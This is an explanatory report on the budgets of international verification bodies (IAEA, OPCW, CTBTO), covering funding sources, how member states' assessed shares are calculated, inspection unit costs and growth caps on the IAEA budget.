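# Budgets and financing of international verification bodies

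## How international inspectorates are paid for

In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told member states that the agency would pause its operational activities in December because a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year was missing. Deutsch reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the shortfall could also halt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

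International inspectorates check, on behalf of all the parties to a treaty, whether each party is keeping to it. Nearly all their money comes from governments, including those they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses inspections, measurements and analysis, together known as safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies that the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy any chemical weapons they hold and that their chemical industries do not make new ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. It is formally still a preparatory commission because the treaty is not yet in force.

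### Three sources of money

International inspectorates get most of their money from assessed contributions, yearly payments that each member state is legally required to make. These payments finance the regular budget, which the member states approve, and a scale of assessments sets the percentage each state owes. Under the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), the United States owed €17.6 million and Tuvalu €800. A state owes the same sum however many inspections it receives. OPCW member states approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026 and planned to raise €80.0 million of it, or 96%, through assessed contributions (OPCW, 2025). According to the CTBTO's *The Organization*, the CTBTO is also funded mainly by assessed contributions.

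Governments can give more than they owe through extrabudgetary contributions, which are voluntary money or help outside the regular budget, often for a purpose the donor has chosen. They may give cash, equipment, or an expert whose salary the home government keeps paying. Thirteen states made such contributions to the CTBTO in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The EU (2026) says it has given the CTBTO more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, for purposes that include the sensor network, inspection equipment and training. The OPCW's mission in Syria is designed to be funded mainly by voluntary contributions, and member states set aside only €438,498 for it in the 2026 budget.

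The remaining source is a charge to the inspected state. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that have declared chemical weapons reimburse the OPCW for verifying their destruction. The OPCW expected €247,835 from these charges in 2026, about 0.3% of its budget. The IAEA expected to recover €1.5 million under safeguards agreements in the same year, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025).

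The source of funding matters because funders can stop paying. Under assessed contributions, a state under suspicion can rarely block an inspection by withholding its money, since most states' shares are tiny. The few states with large shares pose the greater risk. Voluntary contributions give the same leverage to donors, who can start a project quickly but can also let it lapse. Charging the inspected state is fair because the government that made the weapons pays for the checking. But the income depends on a government that may have little desire for inspections, and it ends once the weapons are gone.

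Two states can also verify a treaty without an international inspectorate. Under bilateral arms treaties such as New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each government trains and pays its own inspectors and sends them to the other's bases. Each side bears its own costs, so there is no common budget, scale of assessments or shared fund. This arrangement suits two rich rivals with large defence ministries, but it would work far less well for the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of which could not maintain their own chemical weapons inspectors.

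### One euro's path through the IAEA

The IAEA's permanent staff, called the secretariat, drafts a two-year budget more than a year before any of the money pays for an inspection. For 2026 and 2027, it asked for the existing budget plus 3.8% a year to cover rising prices, a figure based partly on a European Central Bank survey of forecasters from October 2024. Member states rejected the increase and agreed to hold the budget at its 2025 amount, a rule called zero nominal growth. This cut €51.0 million from the proposal over the two years.

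Two IAEA bodies must approve the budget. The 35-member Board of Governors recommends a version to the General Conference, which includes all 180 member states. In 2025 the Board put forward a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, and the Conference was due to consider it that September. The Conference approves the money in sections, one of which is for nuclear verification. Under the draft resolution in the IAEA's budget, the Director General needs the Board's approval to move money between sections, so staff cannot cover a shortage in safeguards from, say, the nuclear power programme without it.

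Interest and travel rebates cover €3.1 million of the budget, and member states owe the other €439.0 million according to the scale of assessments. The agency bills them partly in euros and partly in dollars because it spends in both and wants to avoid losses when the exchange rate moves. For the operating part of the 2026 budget, the split is about 86% euros to 14% dollars.

While the IAEA waits for contributions to arrive, it can draw on its Working Capital Fund, a reserve that stood at €15.2 million in 2025. The secretariat proposed no change for 2026. At the rate of spending in the 2026 budget, the fund would last less than two weeks. The agency calls this a significant risk and was preparing a proposal to enlarge the fund.

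The agency spends 39 cents of each euro in its operating budget on nuclear verification. About 34 of those cents pay for safeguards work itself, three for services shared across the agency, and two for management and other verification tasks. Across all the agency's programmes, 74 cents of each operating euro go on salaries and benefits and only four on travel. Most of the money for inspections therefore pays for the time of trained people, both in the field and at headquarters. This also makes a sudden shortage of money hard to manage, since an agency can cancel trips within weeks but cannot reduce its staff nearly as fast.

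### Money approved and money received

An approved budget authorizes an inspectorate to spend money but does not provide the cash. How much an inspectorate can do in a given month depends on its liquidity, the cash it has on hand to pay its bills, which excludes money it is owed. Arrears are assessed contributions that remain unpaid after their due date. At the OPCW, a contribution is due 30 days after the member state receives the bill, or on the first day of the year if that is later. In November 2025, 32 OPCW member states were in arrears.

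The gap between assessed and collected contributions can be wide. By 31 December 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's assessed contributions, and only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. A year earlier, it had collected 95% of the dollar portion and 93% of the euro portion. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) that the OPCW was still owed about €20 million in 2026 contributions on 23 November of that year. The OPCW aims to keep between €8 million and €9 million in its Working Capital Fund, less than half the amount owed.

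When member states pay their contributions late, an inspectorate still receives the money, but often too late for the work it was meant to fund. The OPCW, for example, ended up with a balance of €3.4 million from the 2023 financial year. Its financial regulations call such a balance a "cash surplus", a term the OPCW considers misleading because most of the money in these balances has historically come from states that paid too late for the agency to use it that year. Member states did not decide how to use the 2023 balance until November 2025, when they put about half of it into cybersecurity and the protection of the headquarters building.

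The CTBTO had a larger balance, $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023. Its member states gave up their claim to $12.4 million of that, and $9.9 million of what they gave up went to the upkeep of the sensor network. This helped the organisation get through 2026 without a budget increase, though nobody can plan on having such a balance.

### Operating and capital spending

Budgets also separate operating spending, such as salaries, travel and rent, from capital spending on things that last for years, such as laboratories, computer systems and detectors. Under its rules, the IAEA may not use operating money for major investments or capital money for operations. Of its €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, €436.1 million is for operations and €6.0 million for capital.

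The IAEA put its capital needs for 2026 at €34.2 million. The regular budget covered €6 million, and the agency hoped that donors would cover the remaining €28.2 million. Nuclear verification needed €12.1 million, of which the regular budget covered €1.0 million. All of that €1.0 million went towards safeguards for J-MOX, a Japanese plant for making fuel that contains plutonium, and those safeguards needed another €2.4 million from other sources. The programme that replaces ageing safeguards equipment needed €8.4 million in 2026 and received nothing from the regular budget.

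A government looking for savings can put off buying a new detector for a year and notice no difference, whereas inspectors leave if they are not paid. The effects of the delay appear later. The CTBTO's network is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and by the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 of the stations as meeting its technical requirements. It has postponed replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life.

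An organisation can spend more than its annual budget by drawing on capital funds. The CTBTO spent $158.0 million in 2025 on a budget of $139.3 million. Of that spending, $35.4 million came from its Capital Investment Fund and multi-year funds.

### Budgets for 2026

The sums below are planned amounts for the year, not cash received. They come from the budget documents of the IAEA and OPCW and the annual report of the CTBTO.

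| Organisation | Sum for 2026 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, regular budget | €442.1 million | Budget as submitted to the General Conference |
| of which nuclear verification | €171.4 million | 39% of the operating budget; mostly safeguards |
| IAEA, total resources | €758.9 million | Regular budget plus voluntary money, much of it still to be raised |
| OPCW | €82.9 million | Approved budget |
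| of which verification | €33.2 million | 40% of the approved budget |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | Approved budget, in dollars and euros counted at €1 = $1 |

The IAEA's total of €758.9 million is the easiest to misread. It includes €187.6 million for activities that had no funding when the agency drew up the budget and for which it planned to seek donors. Another €129.1 million is for technical cooperation, which helps countries use nuclear science in fields such as cancer treatment and farming and has little to do with inspection. The agency planned to use €223.7 million from all sources, including capital, for nuclear verification, and had yet to raise €51.3 million, or 23%, of that.

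The budget figures for verification probably understate its cost, because they leave out the payrolls, lawyers and offices that inspectors need to do their work. The OPCW puts administration in a separate budget chapter, and the IAEA has a separate programme of €94.6 million for policy, management and administration. The CTBTO's staff numbers give some idea of the proportion. At the end of 2025, 218 of its 325 staff on fixed-term contracts worked in verification and the other 107 in management, administration and external relations.

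The CTBTO budgets in two currencies, $80.6 million and €58.7 million for 2026, and calculates its total by counting each euro as one dollar. At the exchange rate Deutsch used for the OPCW's budget in November 2026, the two sums come to about $145 million.

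## How each member state's share is calculated

Article XIV of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency, requires the Board of Governors to divide the agency's expenses among members according to a scale set by the General Conference. The Conference must be guided by the principles the United Nations uses for its own regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*. This guidance allows the IAEA to depart from the UN's percentages. The agency charges the United States a higher percentage than the UN does and gives some poorer members a discount on safeguards.

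### The United Nations scale

An 18-member Committee on Contributions works out the UN scale from national statistics, and the General Assembly adopts it for three years at a time. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) shows how each step of the calculation changes each state's rate for 2025 to 2027.

The calculation starts with gross national income, which is everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The Committee converts it into dollars, averages it over several years and works out each state's share of the world total. The United States starts at 24.976%, China at 18.448% and Bangladesh at 0.460%.

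Next, for countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, the Committee subtracts an eighth of their foreign debt from each year's income, on the assumption that they repay it over eight years. This has little effect. Bangladesh's share, for example, drops to 0.455%.

Relief for low income per head matters far more. A state whose average income, after the debt adjustment, is below the world average gets this reduction in its share:

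reduction = 80% × (1 − state's income per head ÷ world average income per head)

Bangladesh had an average income of $2,546 per head, 78% below the world average of $11,685. Its share therefore falls by about 63%, from 0.455% to 0.169%. States above the world average make up the difference in proportion to their incomes, which raises Germany's share from 4.576% to 5.416%. The United States takes no part in this adjustment because a ceiling will fix its rate anyway.

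The remaining steps set limits. Every state pays at least 0.001%, and the poorest states, which the UN lists as least developed countries, each pay at most 0.010%. This cap lowers Bangladesh's rate from 0.168% to 0.010%. No state pays more than 22%, which lowers the US rate from 25.283% and leaves the other states to cover the difference of 3.283 percentage points. Germany ends up at 5.692%, about a quarter more than its share of world income.

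The Committee does the whole calculation twice, once with incomes from 2020 to 2022 and once with incomes from 2017 to 2022, and averages the results. A country's bill for 2026 therefore depends partly on its income in 2017.

The 22% ceiling resulted more from bargaining than from statistics. The General Assembly lowered it from 25% in December 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the Assembly was responding to the US administration's efforts to meet conditions that Congress had set for paying US arrears to the UN. The change permanently reduced the share owed by the United States, the largest contributor.

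China's rate has risen from 15.254% in the 2022–2024 scale to 20.004% now. Its average income of $11,683 per head is almost exactly the world average, so it gets almost no relief and pays only part of the surcharge on richer states. If its income per head rises clearly above the average, it will pay the full surcharge.

### From the UN rate to the IAEA base rate

The IAEA and the UN have slightly different members. The Holy See and the Cook Islands belong to the IAEA but not to the UN, and some small UN members have not joined the IAEA. The UN rates of the IAEA's 180 members add up to 99.965%, so the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) uses a coefficient to adjust them to 100%.

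The coefficient does not apply to the largest payer, whose rate the IAEA sets at 25%, or to the 21 members at the 0.001% minimum. The agency takes these 22 states out of both totals and divides what is left:

(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.9619599

Every other member multiplies its UN rate by this number to get its IAEA base rate. Germany's 5.692% becomes 5.475%, and China's 20.004% becomes 19.243%.

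Other members get a discount of nearly 4% because the United States pays a higher rate at the IAEA than at the UN. The IAEA gives the difference in membership as the reason for the coefficient, but that difference has almost no effect. If the United States paid 22% at the IAEA, as it does at the UN, the coefficient would be about 1.0004.

### Shielding

The IAEA splits its regular budget into safeguards and all other programmes before calculating each member's share. For 2026, safeguards come to €172.4 million and the other programmes to €266.6 million. Every member pays its base rate for the other programmes, but some pay less than that rate for safeguards, an arrangement the agency calls shielding.

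Shielding began in 1971, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had entered into force the year before, and it required every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The IAEA's costs were about to rise sharply, and most of the states that needed new agreements were developing countries. Members agreed to shield these countries by giving them partial relief and charging the other states more. The IAEA listed 74 qualifying members in 1981 and 105 by 2006. In the 2006 scale, for example, Algeria's base rate was 0.073%, but the relief lowered its final share to 0.055%.

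The IAEA began phasing out shielding, a discount on some members' safeguards contributions, in 2006, over periods of seven to 25 years depending on a country's income. China and India were in a group whose phase-out ended in 2024. The IAEA still calls 122 members "shielded", but only 41 of them get a discount in 2026. Those 41 pay 88% of their base rate towards safeguards, which saves them about €71,000 in total. The 32 "unshielded" members, mostly rich countries, cover that sum.

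Viet Nam receives nearly half of this relief. Mayhew and Kirsten describe the last group as the least developed countries, but Viet Nam is not on the UN's current list of them.

### Three bills for 2026

The table shows how the bills of a large payer, a middle payer and a shielded state are calculated from their incomes. The amounts come from the draft scale that the Director General submitted to the General Conference in 2025, published in French as the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025). They are proposed bills, not cash received, and follow the agency's practice of counting one dollar as one euro.

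| Step | United States | Brazil | Viet Nam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 24.976% | 1.864% | 0.369% |
| UN rate | 22.000% | 1.411% | 0.159% |
| IAEA base rate | 25.000% (fixed) | 1.411% × 0.96196 = 1.357% | 0.159% × 0.96196 = 0.153% |
| Other programmes | 25.000% of €266.55 million = €66.64 million | 1.357% of €266.55 million = €3.62 million | 0.153% of €266.55 million = €0.408 million |
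| Safeguards | 38.728% of €111.37 million = €43.13 million | 1.357% of €172.42 million = €2.34 million | 88% of 0.153% of €172.42 million = €0.232 million |
| Total bill | €109.77 million | €5.96 million | €0.640 million |
| Final share of the budget | 25.005% | 1.357% | 0.146% |

Brazil's shielding ended in 2019, so it pays its base rate on both parts of the budget. Viet Nam pays 88% of its base rate on safeguards, which saves it about €32,000, and its full base rate on the other programmes.

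The 32 unshielded members split the €111.37 million of the safeguards budget that remains after contributions from the shielded members and those that pay their plain base rate. The unshielded members' base rates add up to 64.552%, and the US rate is 25%, so the US pays 38.728% of the €111.37 million. Shielding now adds less than €28,000 to the US safeguards bill.

### A few states pay most of the budget

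The United States and China together owe 44% of the IAEA's assessed contributions for 2026. Japan owes another 6.7%, so the three countries owe more than half. The ten largest contributors owe 73%, and the other 170 members owe the rest. Burundi, for example, owes about €4,200.

In 2022 the United States contributed $105 million, or 25%, of the IAEA's regular budget of about $418 million, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The US share at the OPCW for 2026 is 22%, the same as at the UN.

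Under the Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), each member has one vote in the General Conference regardless of how much it pays, and setting the amount of the budget requires a two-thirds majority. The 120 members that pay the least make up two-thirds of the membership and together owe about 2% of the total.

At the International Atomic Energy Agency, members that pay small shares cannot simply vote for a larger budget at the expense of the rest, because the General Conference can only accept the Board of Governors' version or send it back. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, and the Statute reserves at least ten Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Large payers can also exert pressure by paying late.

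### Ability to pay, or amount to inspect?

In the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), the General Assembly reaffirmed as a fundamental principle that members should share costs "broadly according to capacity to pay". This suits an inspectorate because a country with no reactors still benefits when inspectors confirm that its neighbour is not building a bomb, so it makes sense for both to contribute. It also means that poor countries can join without a bill they cannot afford, and that a government cannot reduce its dues by keeping inspectors out.

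Governments disagree about how to measure ability to pay. Some members of the Committee on Contributions object that the relief for low incomes reaches too many countries. Of the 133 countries that receive it, 106 are middle-income. Most states with incomes above the world average now pay about 30% more than their share of world income, and the Committee has discussed capping that excess. Other members reply that the relief is working as intended, that rates for many developing countries have already risen sharply, and that a cap would take back help meant for poorer states. The ceiling on a single state's share is harder to defend on either view, because it lowers the bill of the state with the largest income.

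An alternative is to charge the states that have the most to inspect. The argument for this is that a government that builds a nuclear plant creates inspection costs for everyone else. Japan, for example, pays less than seven cents of each euro that the regular budget provides for safeguards at its J-MOX fuel plant. If Japan paid the whole cost, it would have more reason to design plants that are cheap to inspect. GAO reports that the expansion of nuclear power is likely to increase demands on the IAEA's resources, which may strengthen the argument.

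Charging by the amount inspected would shift much of the nuclear powers' share to countries such as Japan, Canada and South Korea. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom and Russia, owe €92.8 million for safeguards in 2026, or 54% of the total, although the treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Under the change, states without nuclear weapons would pay more to prove that they had kept their promise not to build them, while the nuclear powers would pay less. The change would also be hard to reconcile with Article XIV, because the UN principles it refers to are based on ability to pay.

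Ability to pay is the better rule for routine inspections under a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Charging by the amount inspected is easier to justify when a state has agreed to give up what is being inspected. The OPCW, for example, verifies the destruction of chemical weapons stocks at the owner's expense. Governments would face the same choice with AI, where they could base contributions on each state's share of AI compute instead of its income.

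## What inspections cost and what drives the price

Many inspectorate staff who work on verifying treaties have desk jobs. In the IAEA's regular budget for 2026, 40% of the money for nuclear verification goes to the three divisions that send inspectors into the field. The rest pays for instruments, laboratories, computer systems, analysts and management. The OPCW (2023) planned a broadly similar split for 2024.

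| Use | IAEA, 2026 budget | OPCW, 2024 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and their field work | €68.6 million (40%) | €14.5 million (44%) |
| Instruments and equipment support | €25.0 million (15%) | €4.1 million (13%) |
| Laboratories | €12.6 million (7%) | €2.9 million (9%) |
| Data systems and analysis | €32.6 million (19%) | €3.1 million (9%) |
| Planning, training, management and other | €32.6 million (19%) | €8.2 million (25%) |
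| Total for verification | €171.4 million | €32.8 million |

The two columns are not exactly comparable. The IAEA's field divisions also evaluate countries from headquarters, so the first row includes some desk work. The OPCW pays for its general computer systems (€4.8 million in 2024) from its administration budget, so its data work looks cheaper than it is.

The OPCW's Inspectorate, the division that employs its inspectors, had a budget of €22.3 million for 2024. Staff costs accounted for 73% of that, almost the same share as at the IAEA, while inspection travel accounted for 14% and interpreters for about 3%.

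Laboratory and data costs depend more on the samples and data that inspectors and others send back than on the number of trips. The IAEA received about 11% more samples in 2022–2023 than in the previous two years, and it expects further growth. Its analysts also review states' declarations, commercial satellite images and open sources, and they would have to do much of this even in a year with few inspections.

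### Unit costs

Dividing a budget by the amount of work it pays for gives a rough cost per unit. According to GAO, the IAEA's regular budget for 2022 included about $161 million for safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about $124,000 each. Divided among the 188 countries where the agency applied safeguards, it was about $856,000 per country.

The OPCW (2024) counted 248 inspections and 5,908 inspector-days in 2023, when its verification budget was €31.4 million. An inspector-day is one inspector working at a site for one day. The last two rows of the table below cover only the direct costs of chemical industry inspections (travel and allowances, interpreters, shipping and room hire).

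| Unit | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA facility or location, 2022 | $161 million ÷ 1,300 | $124,000 |
| OPCW inspection, 2023 | €31.4 million ÷ 248 | €127,000 |
| OPCW inspector-day, 2023 | €31.4 million ÷ 5,908 | €5,300 |
| OPCW industry inspection, 2024, direct costs | €3.29 million ÷ 200 | €16,400 |
| OPCW industry inspector-day, 2024, direct costs | €3.29 million ÷ 2,760 | €1,190 |

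All of these figures are based on budgets, not actual spending. The first two are close only by coincidence, because the IAEA figure covers a year of safeguards at one place, regardless of the number of visits, while the OPCW figure covers a single inspection.

The direct cost of an industry inspection, €16,400, excludes the inspectors' pay. The OPCW budgeted €11.4 million for its pool of inspectors in 2024 and planned 3,299 inspector-days of routine work, which works out to about €3,450 in pay per inspector-day. Adding direct costs of €1,190 per inspector-day brings the total to €4,640. An average industry inspection takes 13.8 inspector-days, so it costs about €64,000 with pay included. This estimate is probably a little high, because the pay budget also covers time inspectors spend training and standing ready for emergencies, such as an alleged chemical attack.

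The full cost is the relevant figure for a government that wants to set up a new inspectorate, because it would have to hire the inspectors. If it only wants a few more inspections from an existing inspectorate, it can use the direct cost, provided that the inspectors have time to spare.

In 2025, OPCW member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation's statement on the draft budget, argued that the OPCW could also carry out 241 inspections in 2026 while keeping to zero nominal growth. At 2024 prices, the direct cost of the 31 extra inspections would be about €509,000, or 0.6% of the 2026 budget. The 2027 budget gives India's argument some support. It covers 241 inspections and totals €82.0 million, €0.9 million less than in 2026, although verification funding rises by about €1 million.

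### Why averages mislead

Some sites need far more work than others. In 2023 the OPCW kept inspectors continuously at US plants that were destroying the last declared chemical weapons. Three destruction plants took up 2,572 inspector-days, or 44% of the year's total, even though the last munition was destroyed in early July. That is 857 inspector-days per plant, compared with 11 for an industry inspection. Inspections cost €127,000 on average, but at the 2023 average of €5,300 per inspector-day, each destruction plant cost about €4.6 million to verify and each industry inspection about €61,000.

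Nuclear sites also differ in how much inspection they need. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used fuel, and an enrichment plant could make uranium for a bomb, so inspectors may need to be there all the time. A small store of nuclear material may need only one short visit. Each of these counts as one facility in the IAEA's average of $124,000 per facility.

The cost of inspections depends on the country as well as the site. According to GAO, the IAEA plans its work around the ways a particular country could get a nuclear weapon, not just its nuclear material and types of facility. Two similar reactors in different countries can therefore cost different amounts to safeguard. The IAEA field division that covers Iran has €29.3 million for 2026, about 50% more than either of the other two field divisions. That money also covers other countries, but the difference shows how unevenly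 the work is spread.

For ordinary chemical plants, the price depends mostly on how long inspectors stay. In 2024 the OPCW expected direct costs of about €23,800 for an inspection at a plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which can serve as ingredients for weapons but also have some industrial uses. It expected direct costs of about €13,000 for an inspection at one of the thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals. Schedule 2 inspections take 21.5 inspector-days on average, and inspections at the other plants take 10.4. The direct cost per inspector-day is similar, at €1,105 and €1,247 respectively.

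Combining inspections into fewer trips lowers their cost. For 2024, the OPCW planned 13 inspections of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China, to be done in seven trips. Each trip would take four inspectors ten days, for a total of 280 inspector-days. Thirteen separate trips of the same length would have taken 520. The OPCW put the saving at roughly half. It also combines industry inspections where it can, and in 2023 it made 48 trips that covered more than one inspection.

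The largest saving comes from not visiting most sites in any given year. The OPCW planned to inspect 200 of 4,983 eligible industrial sites in 2024, favoring those that handle the most dangerous chemicals. It would visit 39% of the sites in the highest-risk group but only 3% of the ordinary chemical plants, so an ordinary plant could expect an inspection about once in 34 years. Visiting every site every year would add up to about €71 million in direct costs, compared with a total OPCW budget of €80.5 million in 2024, and the OPCW would also need many more inspectors.

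This approach works if the chance of an inspection is enough to deter cheating, and if missing a violation for some years is tolerable. It suits thousands of low-risk chemical plants better than a handful of plants that could each produce material for a bomb.

### The cost of being ready

Unit costs also change with the amount of work, because an inspectorate cannot quickly adjust its staff. After the American plants finished destroying their weapons, the OPCW planned 3,299 routine inspector-days for 2024, down from 5,168 worked in 2023. The Inspectorate had 147 posts in both years, and the verification budget rose from €31.4 million to €32.8 million, mainly because of higher pay. The cost per routine inspector-day therefore rose by more than 60%, from about €6,100 to €9,950.

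A higher price per inspector-day does not mean that the OPCW became wasteful, because member states also pay it to keep people who can recognise a nerve agent, handle old munitions and leave at short notice. In 2023, missions outside the routine programme took up 740 inspector-days, and nobody can predict how many the next year will need. An inspectorate's price per inspector-day may only reflect whether it is busy or holding staff in reserve.

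### A regime built on sensors

The CTBTO relies on instruments instead of regular visits. Its stations detect shock waves and sound, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Its 2026 budget of $139.3 million works out to about $413,000 for each of the 337 stations and laboratories in the planned network, more than three times the IAEA's average for 2022.

The comparison overstates the CTBTO's verification cost, because its figure covers the whole organisation while the IAEA's covers only safeguards. If verification takes the same share of the CTBTO's budget as of its staff, about two-thirds, the cost falls to about $277,000 per facility.

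A station also works all year. Even with the whole budget divided among the facilities, each one costs about $1,130 a day, roughly a fifth of the average cost of an OPCW inspector-day in 2023. Sensors are much cheaper than people for tasks that require constant watching, such as listening for nuclear explosions. But they work for this treaty because a large explosion sends out signals that instruments can detect from far away, while a chemical plant making a small batch of an illegal chemical sends out no such signal.

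Sensor networks still need staff to maintain the stations, keep data flowing and decide whether a signal came from an earthquake or a bomb. The CTBTO has 218 verification staff, slightly more than the 211 posts in the OPCW's two verification programmes in 2024, even though the OPCW depends on inspectors.

The annual budget also leaves out much of the cost of building the network and replacing its equipment. States have spread construction over almost three decades and still have not finished. In 2025 the CTBTO's spending from capital and multi-year funds equalled a quarter of its annual budget. This spending probably understates the network's long-term needs, because the organisation has postponed major replacements.

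### Remote monitoring

The IAEA already combines inspectors with cameras, seals and radiation detectors that can record what happens at a nuclear plant between visits. Some of these devices send their data to the agency. GAO lists greater use of remote monitoring among the agency's steps to become more efficient as nuclear power grows.

Remote monitoring can save money, but only where it replaces enough inspector time. If equipment, data links and analysis for one site cost €100,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the system would have to replace about 22 inspector-days a year to cover its cost at the OPCW's 2024 price of €4,640 per inspector-day, which includes pay. It would have to replace about 84 if the inspectors stay on the payroll and the agency saves only their travel and other direct costs.

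A plant with continuous inspections could easily pass either test. The American destruction plants used 857 inspector-days each in 2023, so replacing even a tenth of those days would be enough. An ordinary chemical plant could not pass, because an inspection there takes about ten inspector-days and may happen only once in a generation. The saving is also smaller when inspectors have to stay anyway. At the American plants, the OPCW used monitoring and recording equipment in addition to keeping inspectors there continuously.

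The IAEA's 2026 budget includes €57.5 million for instruments, computer systems and information analysis, compared with €68.6 million for the field divisions. Not all of the €57.5 million is for remote monitoring, but every remote system adds to at least one of these three costs. The equipment also wears out, and replacing it in 2026 depends on money from outside the regular budget.

The IAEA does not plan to spend less on inspectors. Funding for its three field divisions stays almost the same from 2025 to 2027, while the agency expects the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards to grow. Remote monitoring may help the same number of inspectors cover more places, but it will not reduce what member states pay.

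Remote data transmission can save money, and the IAEA also wants more of it so that critical checks can continue during a large emergency. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out only 80 industry inspections in 2021 instead of the usual 241.

### Costs outside the averages

The unit costs above omit substantial spending, some of it funded by donors. In 2022 the United States gave IAEA safeguards $31 million in cash and in-kind support on top of its dues, equal to about $24,000 for each facility or location. Donors also gave the OPCW €34.6 million, more than its whole verification budget for 2023, for a new laboratory and training centre that opened that year.

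The IAEA promises its staff health insurance in retirement but sets no money aside for it, so later budgets will have to cover it. At the end of 2023 this liability was €409 million for the whole agency, not only for safeguards. An average cost based on one year's budget includes payments for people who have already retired, but not the full cost of what the agency has promised current staff.

Verification bodies also have to pay for security, because inspectors collect military and commercial secrets. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) give a figure of €6 million for the remaining work on its headquarters perimeter, including a new fence, gates and guardhouse, which is nearly twice the direct cost of a year's industry inspections.

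Inspected states and companies bear further costs that do not appear in any inspectorate's budget. Governments collect data from industry and send it to the OPCW, which listed 5,401 declarable industrial facilities at the end of 2023. The United States alone made 20 submissions about its chemical weapons that year, including notices, plans and amendments to earlier declarations. During an inspection, plant staff have to escort the inspectors, find records and answer questions, and they may have to interrupt their normal work.

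The state may still have work to do after the inspectors leave. In 116 of the 196 industry inspections in 2023, the OPCW recommended that the state add information to its declarations. An inspection that is cheaper for the OPCW is therefore not always cheaper overall. An inspectorate that saves time on site by asking for more paperwork in advance moves part of the cost to the government and the company.

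## Limits on budget growth at the IAEA

Governments and energy companies decide how many nuclear plants to build, and most new plants add to the IAEA's safeguards work. Member states set the agency's budget separately. Since the mid-1980s, they have usually started from the previous year's budget and increased it by no more than inflation.

### Two kinds of cap

Under zero real growth, the budget may rise with inflation but no further:

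next year's budget = this year's budget × (1 + inflation rate)

Under zero nominal growth, the sum stays the same:

next year's budget = this year's budget

If member states hold the IAEA's regular budget at €442.1 million for a year in which prices rise by 2%, the agency loses about €8.7 million in purchasing power, because the budget buys only what €433.4 million bought before (442.1 ÷ 1.02).

The gap widens with each frozen year. At the 3.8% annual rise in costs that the secretariat forecast for 2026 and 2027, the two rules give these budgets:

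| Year | Zero real growth | Zero nominal growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | €458.9 million | €442.1 million | €16.8 million |
| 2027 | €476.3 million | €442.1 million | €34.2 million |
| Both years | €935.2 million | €884.2 million | €51.0 million |

The size of the cut depends heavily on the forecast for cost growth. If costs rose by only 2% a year, the two-year difference would be about €26.7 million.

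A freeze also lowers the starting point for every later budget. If costs keep rising by 3.8% a year, member states would have to raise the budget by 11.8% in 2028 to restore its 2025 purchasing power.

Even zero real growth leaves less money for each plant when the number of plants rises. If that number grew by 2% a year, for example, real spending per plant would fall by about 2% a year under zero real growth, and by about 5.6% a year under a budget freeze with costs rising by 3.8%.

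### The Geneva Group and the exceptions to its rule

Both caps originated with the Geneva Group, which large contributors to UN organisations formed in 1964 to coordinate their positions on budgets. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, write that the group began to impose zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s, regardless of each organisation's function, and later moved to zero nominal growth. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, reports that zero real growth has applied at the IAEA in most years since 1985.

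The group had 17 members in 2016, each paying more than 1% of UN budgets. Most were rich Western states, but Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey and Russia also belonged. China was not a member. The United Kingdom and the United States permanently chair the group. Its members do not speak as a bloc at IAEA meetings, but they coordinate their statements and sometimes lobby the secretariat together. A budget needs a two-thirds majority on the Board, so 12 governors can block one if all 35 vote. The group therefore comes close to having a veto whenever most of its members have seats.

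The members have not always agreed on what the cap should cover. Depending on the administration, the United States has long suggested that "real growth" should mean only spending beyond what the agency needs for its legal duties, especially safeguards, which would allow safeguards spending to grow faster than inflation. Canada, Japan and others wanted a strict cap until the agency had dealt with its remaining inefficiencies. Argentina and Brazil, which are outside the group, were often strict too.

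The largest exception came in 2003, when the agency won a one-off 10% increase in its regular budget with the support of George W. Bush's administration. The increase was spread over 2004 to 2007, or about 2.4% a year.

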